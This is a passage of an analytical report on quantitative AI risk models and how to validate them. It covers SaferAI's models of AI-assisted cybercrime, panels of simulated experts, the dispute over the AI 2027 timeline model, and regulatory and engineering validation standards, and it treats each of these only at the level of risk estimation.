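The example also assumes that an expert who gives a high probability for one step is no more likely to give a high one for the next. If the same half of the experts answered 90% throughout and the other half 20%, the mean would be 27%, almost ten times as high, even though the answers for each step would be the same as before. Bates cautioned that his results depend on fairly specific assumptions about the model's structure. Neither the structure nor the survey answers have been tested against an outcome.

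### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The nonprofit SaferAI has built the most detailed models that connect AI capabilities to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who get no real benefit from AI.
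4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They graded attackers on the RAND Corporation's scale of "operational capacity", which runs from OC1 to OC5.

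| Attacker | Attack | Modelled effect of late-2025 AI on yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur | Phishing and false invoices | Rises, the most of any scenario |
| OC2: one to three people | Data theft and extortion | Rises |
| OC2 | Stealing and selling login details | Rises |
| OC3: about ten professionals | Overloading a company's servers | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small firm | Rises |
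| OC3 | Ransomware against a large firm | Falls |
| OC4: a leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a regional power company | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major power company | Rises |
| OC5: a top state unit | Espionage against an arms maker | Falls |

In every scenario, the expected damage is a product:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

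The probability of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each tactic in the model, because the attacker has to succeed at all of them. The model uses up to 14 tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do, such as gaining access to a network and then moving through it. The experts estimate each probability on the assumption that the previous tactic worked. If the attacker can try two independent techniques for the same tactic, with probabilities *p* and *q* of working, the tactic succeeds with probability *p* + *q* − *pq*.

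Suppose that 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, that an attack must succeed at three tactics with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, and that each successful attack does $1 million of damage. The expected annual damage is 20 × 50 × 0.10 × $1 million, or $100 million. If AI raises the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success by 30% each, and raises each probability by a tenth of its value, the expected damage rises to about $292 million. Errors of the same size in the experts' answers would change the result just as much.

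#### The baseline

The team based its estimates for a world without useful AI on figures from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, mostly from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. This part of the model has the most data, but the data are poor. Attackers publicise only their successes, victims often keep quiet, and different sources give very different values for the same statistic. One specialist reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted the specialist's proposed changes.

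To test this kind of review, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to one reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer who notices only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The test also shows only that he could recognise altered figures, and the unaltered ones could still be wrong.

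#### From benchmark scores to attack probabilities

The AI indicators come from two benchmarks. Cybench has about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has about 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty but none harder. The experts then estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI would be to develop a certain type of malware.

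Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the team needed a rule for placing them on this scale. The best system on its BountyBench list, a version of OpenAI's o3, had found five vulnerabilities, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. It had actually solved two of those tasks and three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect, and it is unclear whether it places systems too high or too low.

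The human experts had seen only five BountyBench tasks, so the team used the hardest of these that was easier than the 14th-ranked task, and identified it as "librechat". The report ranks that task 13th in its text but 16th in its table of chosen tasks. If the table is right, the team should have used a much easier task, ranked 3rd, and the human panel's figure for late-2025 AI is probably too high.

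These scores are now out of date. The team based its "state of the art" setting for Cybench on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the tasks. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of the Cybench tasks it ran. The BountyBench setting was already out of date when the team used it, because the public leaderboard did not include newer systems. Murray and colleagues chose only benchmarks on which the best systems still scored well below the maximum, since a benchmark that every leading system passes can't be used to compare them. Cybench no longer meets that condition. For quantities tied to Cybench, the report's "saturated" setting now applies, and the model has no higher setting for systems that improve further.

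#### Fitting distributions and running the simulation

For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. For probabilities, the team fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*:

peak = (*α* − 1)/(*α* + *β* − 2)

mean = *α*/(*α* + *β*)

If an expert's best guess for a tactic's probability of success is 20%, and the expert is about 80% sure that it is between 10% and 40%, a Beta distribution with parameters of roughly 3 and 9 fits those estimates. The distribution peaks at 20%, but its mean is 25%. For an attack with three such tactics, multiplying the means gives 1.6%, about twice the 0.8% from multiplying the best guesses.

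Numbers of attackers and sums of money have no natural upper limit, so the team uses a PERT distribution for them. A PERT distribution is a Beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest value *a* to a highest value *b*, with a peak at *m* and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.

The team represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, with the benchmark scores at the top and the quantities that depend on them below. In each trial, the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every quantity from that expert's distributions. This keeps a pessimist's answers together, which avoids the mistake that accounts for the difference between 2.8% and 27% in the six-step example. However, the simulation treats the quantities within one expert's answers as independent, so it does not account for the fact that an expert who underestimates how well companies defend themselves will probably do so at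 every tactic.

The formula also leaves out how attackers and defenders react. If AI doubles the probability of success, the expected damage doubles. But crime would then be more profitable, and if that doubled the number of attackers, the expected damage would quadruple. Better defences would reduce the damage, but the models hold defences constant.

### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

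The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to join a Delphi study, and nine accepted. These experts estimated ten quantities for only one scenario, ransomware against a small firm. Each quantity had five difficulty levels, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round. There were two rounds, with an online workshop in between.

For the other scenarios, the team instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five invented experts. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values. The team used simulated experts because few people know both AI and the relevant field, and their time is expensive. For the same reasons, participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues saw simulated experts as a possible supplement to or replacement for human experts.

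In the ransomware scenario, where the two panels can be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the formula multiplies these three quantities, estimates 54% lower on each would be enough to reduce the total to a tenth. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

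Neither panel was entirely consistent. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve harder tasks, although they had been told that it could also solve all the easier ones.

The declines in two scenarios in the earlier table may also come partly from the simulated experts. They argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean of a skewed distribution. Suppose the baseline damage per attack is at least $0.1 million, most likely $1 million and at most $20 million, which gives a PERT mean of $4 million. If a simulated expert answers $0.5 million, $1.2 million and $3 million,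 the most likely damage rises by 20%, but the mean falls by two thirds to $1.4 million.

#### How wide the final intervals are

The report's charts show the middle half of each distribution of total risk. For the human panel, the distribution is so skewed that its mean lies above this middle half. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the damage follows a normal curve with standard deviation *σ*, then:

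mean/median = e^(*σ*²/2)

75th percentile/median = e^(0.674*σ*)

The mean can exceed the 75th percentile only if *σ* is above 1.35, which makes the 95th percentile at least 85 times the 5th. By contrast, the top of the loss-of-control preprint's 90% interval was only 1.3 times the bottom, even though loss of control is a future event and much harder to study than ransomware.

The human panel's uncertainty grew as the imagined AI became more capable, which is sensible because nobody had yet seen what such systems could do. The simulated panel's uncertainty did not follow this pattern, although it was lowest for the AI that existed at the time.

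Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact figures for decisions. Nobody has yet compared the models' output with records of actual attacks, although the method makes such a test possible. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses don't change, someone should review its estimates. A failed prediction would still be hard to interpret, because the models assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the best AI and that nobody improves their defences.

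### How far simulated experts can stand in for people

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested panels of simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five to predict it from the other agents' results. On three benchmarks, panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. A prediction equal to the average of the other agents' results would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

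Nearly all of this skill came from knowing the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names, describing the benchmark barely helped. The panels evidently knew a lot about which AI systems are better than others, which helps in predicting benchmark scores. But SaferAI needs to know how a given score relates to a criminal's chances of breaking into a company, and no benchmark measures that.

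The simulated experts' stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals.

The panels also had much less variety than their size suggests. In the first round of a repeat of SaferAI's ransomware study, answers from different invented experts on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.8 points for the same invented expert on two different language models. After the panel saw a summary of its answers, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points, while the second was still 4.4. Five invented experts on one language model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and SaferAI used only one language model.

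Comparisons with human panels gave mixed results. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated how likely criminals were to develop malware successfully with AI help, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them, but agreement with people is weak evidence of accuracy when the people disagree this much. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level by 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120.

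The repeat of the ransomware study shows that simulated panels can be rerun quickly, whereas a human panel would have taken weeks to reassemble. Both simulated panels had estimated ransom payments well below the human figure. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and the written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question was about the size of a payment that a victim does make. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. However, analysts who reword only the questions that produce disagreement will overstate how closely simulated and human panels agree. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI report, so the two projects are not fully independent.

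### Many narrow questions or one direct question

Some AI safety researchers doubt that SaferAI's long chain of estimates is worth the effort. They would instead describe an AI system to cybersecurity experts in detail and ask how much damage it is likely to cause in a year. An expert can consider effects that the designers of a fixed formula may have left out. For example, profitable attacks attract more criminals, companies spend more on security when losses rise, and governments may step in.

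*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* directly asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The question is clear and the answer is easy to use, but the two percentages don't show which steps toward an epidemic the experts think AI would make easier. By the rule of three, it would also take about 200 years without such an epidemic to provide strong evidence against even the higher estimate.

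SaferAI argues for narrow questions partly because its experts reported that they are easier to reason about. People who answer a broad question may have different attacks in mind without realising it. Dividing an attack into steps also shows which steps matter most, so a company can decide where to improve its defences. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the more finely they divide an attack, the more real-world routes they leave out, whereas an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for those routes implicitly.

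SaferAI also found it easier to reach agreement on narrow questions. Critics reply that this may only hide the disagreement. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total damage, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, which the organisers have already decided by choosing the formula. This objection is strong when experts understand the broad question in the same way, but when they understand it differently, narrow questions can remove a disagreement that was only about wording.

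Experiments on ordinary estimation problems show that splitting a problem into parts can make estimates better or worse. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported on 280 people who estimated ten quantities, either directly or by multiplying estimates of their parts. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, such as a number in the hundreds of millions that few people have any feel for. Otherwise it often made the estimates worse. Total cybercrime damage is probably extreme and uncertain enough for splitting to help. But the people in the experiment were estimating fixed facts, so the results don't show how well splitting works when one part of the problem reacts to another.

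Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on AI risk. The SaferAI team would like to check one against the other, but has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts. The comparison would be useful even without data on outcomes. If the same nine people gave a direct estimate that was a tenth of the one their narrow answers imply, the formula or their understanding of the questions would need work.

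### A network that learns from new evidence

SaferAI's network runs in one direction, from benchmark scores to damage. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a network that would also be updated with data from events. AI companies' safety policies often promise action once a model gives attackers "meaningful" or "significant" help, without defining those words. The paper suggests defining the limit as a probability and calculating it with a Bayesian network, and uses phishing as an example.

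Their network would combine experts' opinions with data by treating each opinion as if it were a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of AI-written phishing emails would fool their targets, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 20 cases, or 6 successes and 14 failures. A trial then finds that 18 out of 30 emails succeed. The updated estimate is:

(6 + 18)/(20 + 30) = 48%

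If the expert's opinion had counted as 200 cases, the estimate would have moved only to 34%. The weight given to the opinion therefore determines how quickly the network learns from data. Jackson, Raman and colleagues suggest basing this weight on the expert's confidence, which is questionable because many experts in Cooke's studies gave ranges that were too narrow. A weight based on past accuracy would let the data correct an overconfident expert's estimate sooner.

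SaferAI's simpler network can't fully do this kind of learning. Murray and colleagues note that it gives the overall probability of a successful attack but not, for instance, the probability that one tactic succeeds given that another has. A security team that discovered intruders moving through its computer systems could not use the model to work out how they had probably got in.

SaferAI has produced numbers for nine scenarios, while the Berkeley paper mostly describes how to build such a network. The Berkeley paper acknowledges that there are no objective data for validating a network against an intolerable level of risk, and that asking experts whether they agree with the model would not be enough. It proposes adapting the separate checks of structure, categories and probabilities that Pitchforth and Mengersen devised for their airport model. Phishing would be a good test case for these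 checks because researchers can count how many people click on a link.

### The AI 2027 timeline dispute

A forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability is easier to test than a forecast of catastrophe, but its structure can still affect the result more than its inputs do. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It came with a simulation of when AI would be able to replace a company's best programmers. One of the simulation's methods extrapolated the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

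In June 2025, a critic who writes as titotal pointed out that part of the model barely responded to the starting horizon. In that part, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third 4.05, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 months. The next table shows how long it takes to reach tasks of 167 hours, about a month of work.

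| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 months | 31 months |
| 15 seconds | 76 months | 40 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 126 months | 47 months |

With steady doubling, a starting horizon 60,000 times shorter delays the result by more than six years. With accelerating doubling, the delay is only about 15 months, even though an AI limited to 15-millisecond tasks would be useless. Changing one input by a large factor revealed this problem, which running more trials would not have done.

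Lifland accepted several of titotal's criticisms and corrected the model. He and his colleagues still argued that progress could speed up, because going from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-week to two-week tasks. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't particularly support a figure of 10% per doubling. At the end of 2025, the team published a replacement model, which initially forecast the full automation of coding several years later than the original had.

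Researchers regularly measure the time horizons of new AI systems, so there is growing data on this input. One year of data would not be enough to tell the two curves in the example apart, because the accelerating curve would be only about 15% higher than the steady one, well within the usual measurement error. After three years, it would be about 29 times higher. The other part of the forecast, how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace the best programmers, is still a matter of judgment.

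### When tournament forecasts came due

The largest test of forecasters' judgment about AI comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It brought together superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions, and specialists in AI and other global risks. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3%.

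The participants also answered questions about the next few years, and in 2025 the institute published results for those whose outcomes were known. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four questions about AI performance on mathematics and language tests, the superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to what happened, and the specialists about 25%. For example, the superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

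By itself, the Olympiad result favours the specialists' forecast by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. But the four AI questions provide much less evidence than four unrelated questions would, because they all depend on how fast language models improved over the same three years.

The institute also found no connection between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The results are a good reason to distrust low forecasts of AI progress from these superforecasters, but they don't show whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the true risk of extinction, which also depends on how dangerous capable AI turns out to be and how well people control it.

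## Validation standards for AI risk models

Rules in Europe and California require developers of the most capable AI models to assess catastrophic risks, even though forecasters disagree widely about those risks. The rules specify who must assess which risks and how often, but not how to check the assessments.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models, to assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on large-scale harms, requires signatories to develop scenarios for each risk, model the risk, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. Their methods must be "at least state-of-the-art". The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a cell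 in a matrix, or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

Jackson and colleagues point out in their September 2026 paper on the expert workshop that the code does not define a state-of-the-art method of risk modelling and that specialists have not agreed on one. A company could report a figure like the loss-of-control preprint's 12.8% in a format the code accepts, and readers could not tell from the format that the narrow interval around the figure depends on assuming independence.

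Other parts of the chapter come closer to validation. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that allows for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". It must also state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its case for accepting the risk, and revise its report if one of them occurs. For its most capable models, it normally has to send the EU's AI Office an updated report every six months. These duties would make a good framework for testing risk models if someone specified the tests. Because no one has a track record for a complete model of catastrophic risk, those tests could only check the historical accuracy of its parts.

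The European Commission's later publications mostly concern the people who manage and evaluate risk. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets the rules on who inside a company oversees, owns, monitors and provides assurance about risk. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have so much discretion over methods, baselines and formats that their biological risk evaluations are hard to compare. Enforcement may narrow that discretion. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's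 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's law, known as SB 53, relies more on publication. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors and when it updates its approach, which it must review at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. According to the forum summary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law defines such a risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

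The section prescribes no test for a risk model, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that presented a simulation's interval as the full uncertainty might violate that rule, though a court could well accept that the developer had misunderstood its own model. The state's expectations may also change. The California Department of Technology must complete its first yearly review of new evidence and developments by January 1, 2027, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

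### The case for using a model that nobody has validated

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, defends putting numbers on risks even when there are no relevant statistics. She compares this with the usual alternative, in which experts describe a risk in words. Applied to AI catastrophes, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have to make decisions before anyone can compare a model with actual catastrophes.
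2. If they don't use a model, they will rely on unaided judgment, which is also unvalidated.
3. Unaided judgment is bad at comparing risks and at allowing for events that make each other more likely.
4. A quantitative model does both better.
5. They should therefore use the model.

The first premise is hard to dispute, although one option is to wait and run another test. The second leaves out some alternatives. Paté-Cornell criticizes verbal assessments that mix what experts know with their "feelings, fears, and wishes". A panel that answers one direct question with a probability avoids some of that vagueness without building a model.

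The third premise is persuasive. Paté-Cornell cites three storms that met off New England and did far more damage together than they would have done one after another. Someone who rated each storm separately as "moderate" would have missed the danger. She also argues that verbal ratings give a manager no consistent way to divide a limited budget among different failures.

But the fourth premise is true only of a model that includes dependence between safeguards, which the loss-of-control preprint left out. Even a reader with no model could have noticed that the safeguards might all fail for the same reason, a possibility the simulation excluded. Paté-Cornell herself says a good analysis should treat dependence explicitly, include rare extremes and consult experts mainly on the parts of a problem where they have real experience. The first risk analyses of nuclear power plants, for example,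 drew on experience with the Navy's submarine reactors. There is no comparable experience of losing control of an AI system, though there is for earlier steps such as breaking into a computer.

The argument also depends on people remaining as doubtful as the inputs warrant after they see the model's result. If they don't, a precise figure can do harm even when it is the right average. Suppose a company's AI system would bring $10 million in benefits if released, and a catastrophe would cost $1 billion. Release is worthwhile on average if the risk of catastrophe is below 1%. The company's experts think there is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 2.6%, which averages to 0.6%.

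| Choice | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 2.6% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $9 million | −$16 million | $4 million |
| Run a trial that reveals the risk, then decide | $9 million | $0 (no release) | $7.2 million |

A trial is worth up to $3.2 million. Now suppose a model with independent inputs gives the same 0.6%, with an interval of 0.5% to 0.7%. The whole interval is below 1%, so no result the managers consider possible would change their minds, and they cancel the trial.

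Paté-Cornell could answer that the fault lies in the narrow interval, and that a distribution reflecting the real uncertainty would have shown the value of the trial. That is correct, but it means her argument shows that an unvalidated model can be better than unaided judgment only if the model's stated uncertainty is realistic. Showing that it is realistic is a form of validation.

### How nuclear engineers set their standards

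Nuclear engineers had a similar dispute half a century ago. In 1975, the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study estimated the risk of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the rule of three, it would have taken about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt to support that figure from operating experience alone.

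The result depended partly on how the study treated safeguards that might fail together. For some combinations, the analysts took the probability under independence and the probability under complete dependence, and used the geometric mean of the two. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, both fail together 0.01% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second, so the method gives:

√(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%

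This is ten times as cautious as assuming independence. But it is a compromise between two formulas, and nothing about the equipment implies that it is correct.

In 1978, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study to the NRC. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated", partly because data were scarce and failures with a common cause were hard to quantify. It also complained that the calculations were very hard to follow. Even so, it considered the basic method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979, the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable.

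Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American power reactors had operated for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years, and the study's figure implied less than a 5% chance of a core melt in that time. A single accident cannot show how far off the figure was. The study was better at identifying the main sources of risk. It had concluded that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and leaked coolant while the operators misread the situation. Regulators would have done well to use the study to set priorities, even though nobody could rely on its estimate of the total risk.

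American engineering societies first published a standard for nuclear plant risk models in 2002. The NRC uses it when judging whether a plant's model can support a particular regulatory decision. Engineers who did not build the model check it against the standard and list its shortcomings. The plant's owner must then correct them or explain why they don't matter for that decision. Early editions of the standard had three levels of requirements, and the level a model had to meet depended on its intended use.

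Rules for expert panels came from a disagreement between two large studies in the 1980s, which gave very different results for the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. A committee on seismic hazard analysis concluded in 1997 that many of the difficulties in such work come from procedure rather than science. It defined four levels of study, the simplest of which needs only a small team. At the higher levels, some experts argue for particular models, others must evaluate all the models impartially, and peer reviewers follow the work from early on. The organisers try to represent the whole range of technically defensible views rather than press for consensus.

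A panel run this way would have assigned someone to argue that AI safeguards fail together. The panel could still be wrong, because these rules cover how experts reach their judgments but, unlike Cooke's method, don't require scoring the experts on questions with known answers.

### How US regulators treat banks' models

Banks can check many of their models much more easily than nuclear engineers can, because they can compare forecast loan defaults with actual defaults every year. The letter SR 11-7 provided US guidance on testing such models from 2011 until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it.

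The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* ties the rigour of testing to a model's materiality, meaning how much depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. It recommends "effective challenge", criticism from people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get the model changed. It also advises banks to consider whether several models share assumptions or data that could make them all wrong at once. If a model relies heavily on expert judgment, comparing its output with real outcomes helps test that judgment.

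A bank normally validates a model before using it. If an urgent need doesn't allow that, the Federal Reserve advises the bank to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This advice would transfer well to an AI company that needs a risk estimate before the tests are complete.

The guidance is a weaker precedent in other respects. It is not enforceable, and regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes the generative and agentic AI that banks use, though this would not exempt an ordinary simulation of the risks from AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which issued the same guidance, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

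The guidance also excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". Carlsmith's estimate multiplies six probabilities, so it might not count as a model. The exclusion is sensible for a bank's routine sums, but a product of six guesses could influence a decision about a catastrophe. For AI risk, the required tests should depend on the decision the estimate informs, even when the arithmetic is simple.

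### What the 2026 workshop proposed

Jackson and colleagues describe validation and updating as among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. There are no catastrophes to compare a model with, near misses are poorly documented, and records of ordinary cyberattacks seldom show whether AI contributed. A model is also meant to help prevent the outcomes it would be compared with. The workshop participants did not resolve this problem, but they suggested some partial tests.

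#### Internal quality metrics

One suggested check is to measure how sensitive the result is to each input. If large changes in an input barely move the result, an error in that input may matter less. This helps when the model's structure is right. In the AI 2027 timeline model, however, the result barely changed with the starting time horizon, which was a sign of a questionable structure.

The other metric is the stability of Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide credit among contributors. Suppose that learning the true number of attackers would remove 40% of the variance in a damage estimate, learning their success rate would remove 30%, and learning both would remove all of it. The number of attackers contributes 40% if the analyst learns it first and 70% if second. Its Shapley value is the average, 55%. The success rate contributes 60% or 30%, depending on whether the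 analyst learns it second or first, so its Shapley value is 45%. With more inputs, the analyst averages over every possible order.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that if inputs keep the same ranking when different people supply the estimates, the model is at least internally coherent. They acknowledge that it may still misrepresent real risks. A simple model illustrates how little a stable ranking guarantees. It multiplies the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage per success, treats all three as independent, and measures uncertainty by the variance of each quantity's logarithm.

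| Input | Variance of the logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 0.1 | 10% |
| Success rate | 0.3 | 30% |
| Damage per success | 0.6 | 60% |

Because the logarithms add, these shares are also the Shapley values. If all three estimates are ten times too low, the damage is 1,000 times too low, but the variances, shares and ranking are the same. The shares and ranking would also be the same if every range should have been twice as wide on the log scale. A second panel with the same mistaken beliefs would produce the same ranking.

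A stable ranking is therefore another form of convergence. It helps modelers decide which input to investigate next, and an unstable ranking is a good reason to distrust any advice that depends on it. But a stable ranking provides hardly any evidence that the estimate of damage is right.

#### Trials of single steps

The workshop's most promising proposal is to test parts of a risk model against randomised trials. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI system and measure how much better they do than the rest at a task such as a hacking challenge. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the trial's result with the risk model's estimate before using the result to update the model, so that the model isn't validated against data it already includes.

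Suppose a model predicts that AI raises novices' success at one step from 20% to 40%. If a trial has 50 people in each group and finds exactly those rates, the 95% interval for the improvement is:

20 ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.4 × 0.6/50) × 100 ≈ 20 ± 18 points

The result agrees with the prediction, but it would also be compatible with an improvement as small as 3 points or as large as 37. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error falls to about 9 points. Even a large trial tests only one step, for one kind of person, with one AI system. It can't show how many criminals will try or how companies will respond.

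Researchers may need such trials just to keep a baseline. As criminals use AI more widely, records of attacks without it will become scarce, and Jackson and colleagues expect that recruiting participants may become the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

#### A record of assumptions

The paper also recommends listing the assumptions behind every parameter, with the evidence for each assumption and how confident the analysts are in it. The model's maintainers would then check incident reports, threat intelligence and records of how customers use AI systems for signs that an assumption has failed. The participants could not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally favoured updating it after events, such as the release of a much more capable system, rather than only on a fixed schedule.

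For SaferAI's cyberattack models, a record of the assumptions behind each estimate would have shown which estimates to revise when the benchmark scores they relied on went out of date. It would not help with assumptions that nobody had identified.

### Matching the requirements to the use

Jackson and colleagues, like Parker, judge a model by its purpose. A lower bound may be enough to choose which safeguards to improve, but setting a threshold may call for an upper bound. They list matching standards to uses as a subject for further research and set no standards themselves.

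This scheme combines their proposals with inferences from evidence in other fields. The requirements are cumulative, so a model used to set thresholds must also meet the requirements for exploring and ranking.

| Use | Requirement | Checkable test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a risk | Input provenance | A reviewer picks ten inputs at random and finds that each has a source or the label "guess" | Recording the evidence is a proposal from Jackson and colleagues; the random check is an inference |
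| Ranking safeguards | Dependence stress test | The order stays the same when safeguards can fail together | Inference |
| Ranking safeguards | A second model with different assumptions | Both models give the same order, or the analysts explain why not | Proposal from Jackson and colleagues |
| Setting thresholds | Calibrated experts | At least 23 of 30 test intervals, each stated as 90%, contain the true value | Inference from Cooke's studies |
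| Setting thresholds | Registered component forecasts | Results of later trials fall within the published ranges about as often as stated | Comparison with trials is a proposal from Jackson and colleagues; registration is an inference |
| Setting thresholds | Independent review | Reviewers do no other work for the developer, and publish their objections with the replies | Independence is a proposal from Jackson and colleagues; publication is an inference |
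| Setting thresholds | Expiry date | The estimate lapses on a stated date, or earlier if a listed event occurs | The events are a proposal from Jackson and colleagues and resemble a duty in the EU code; the automatic lapse is an inference |
| Declaring a system safe | Upper bound on the risk | The bound stays below the limit without assuming independence | The need for upper bounds comes from Jackson and colleagues; the test is an inference |
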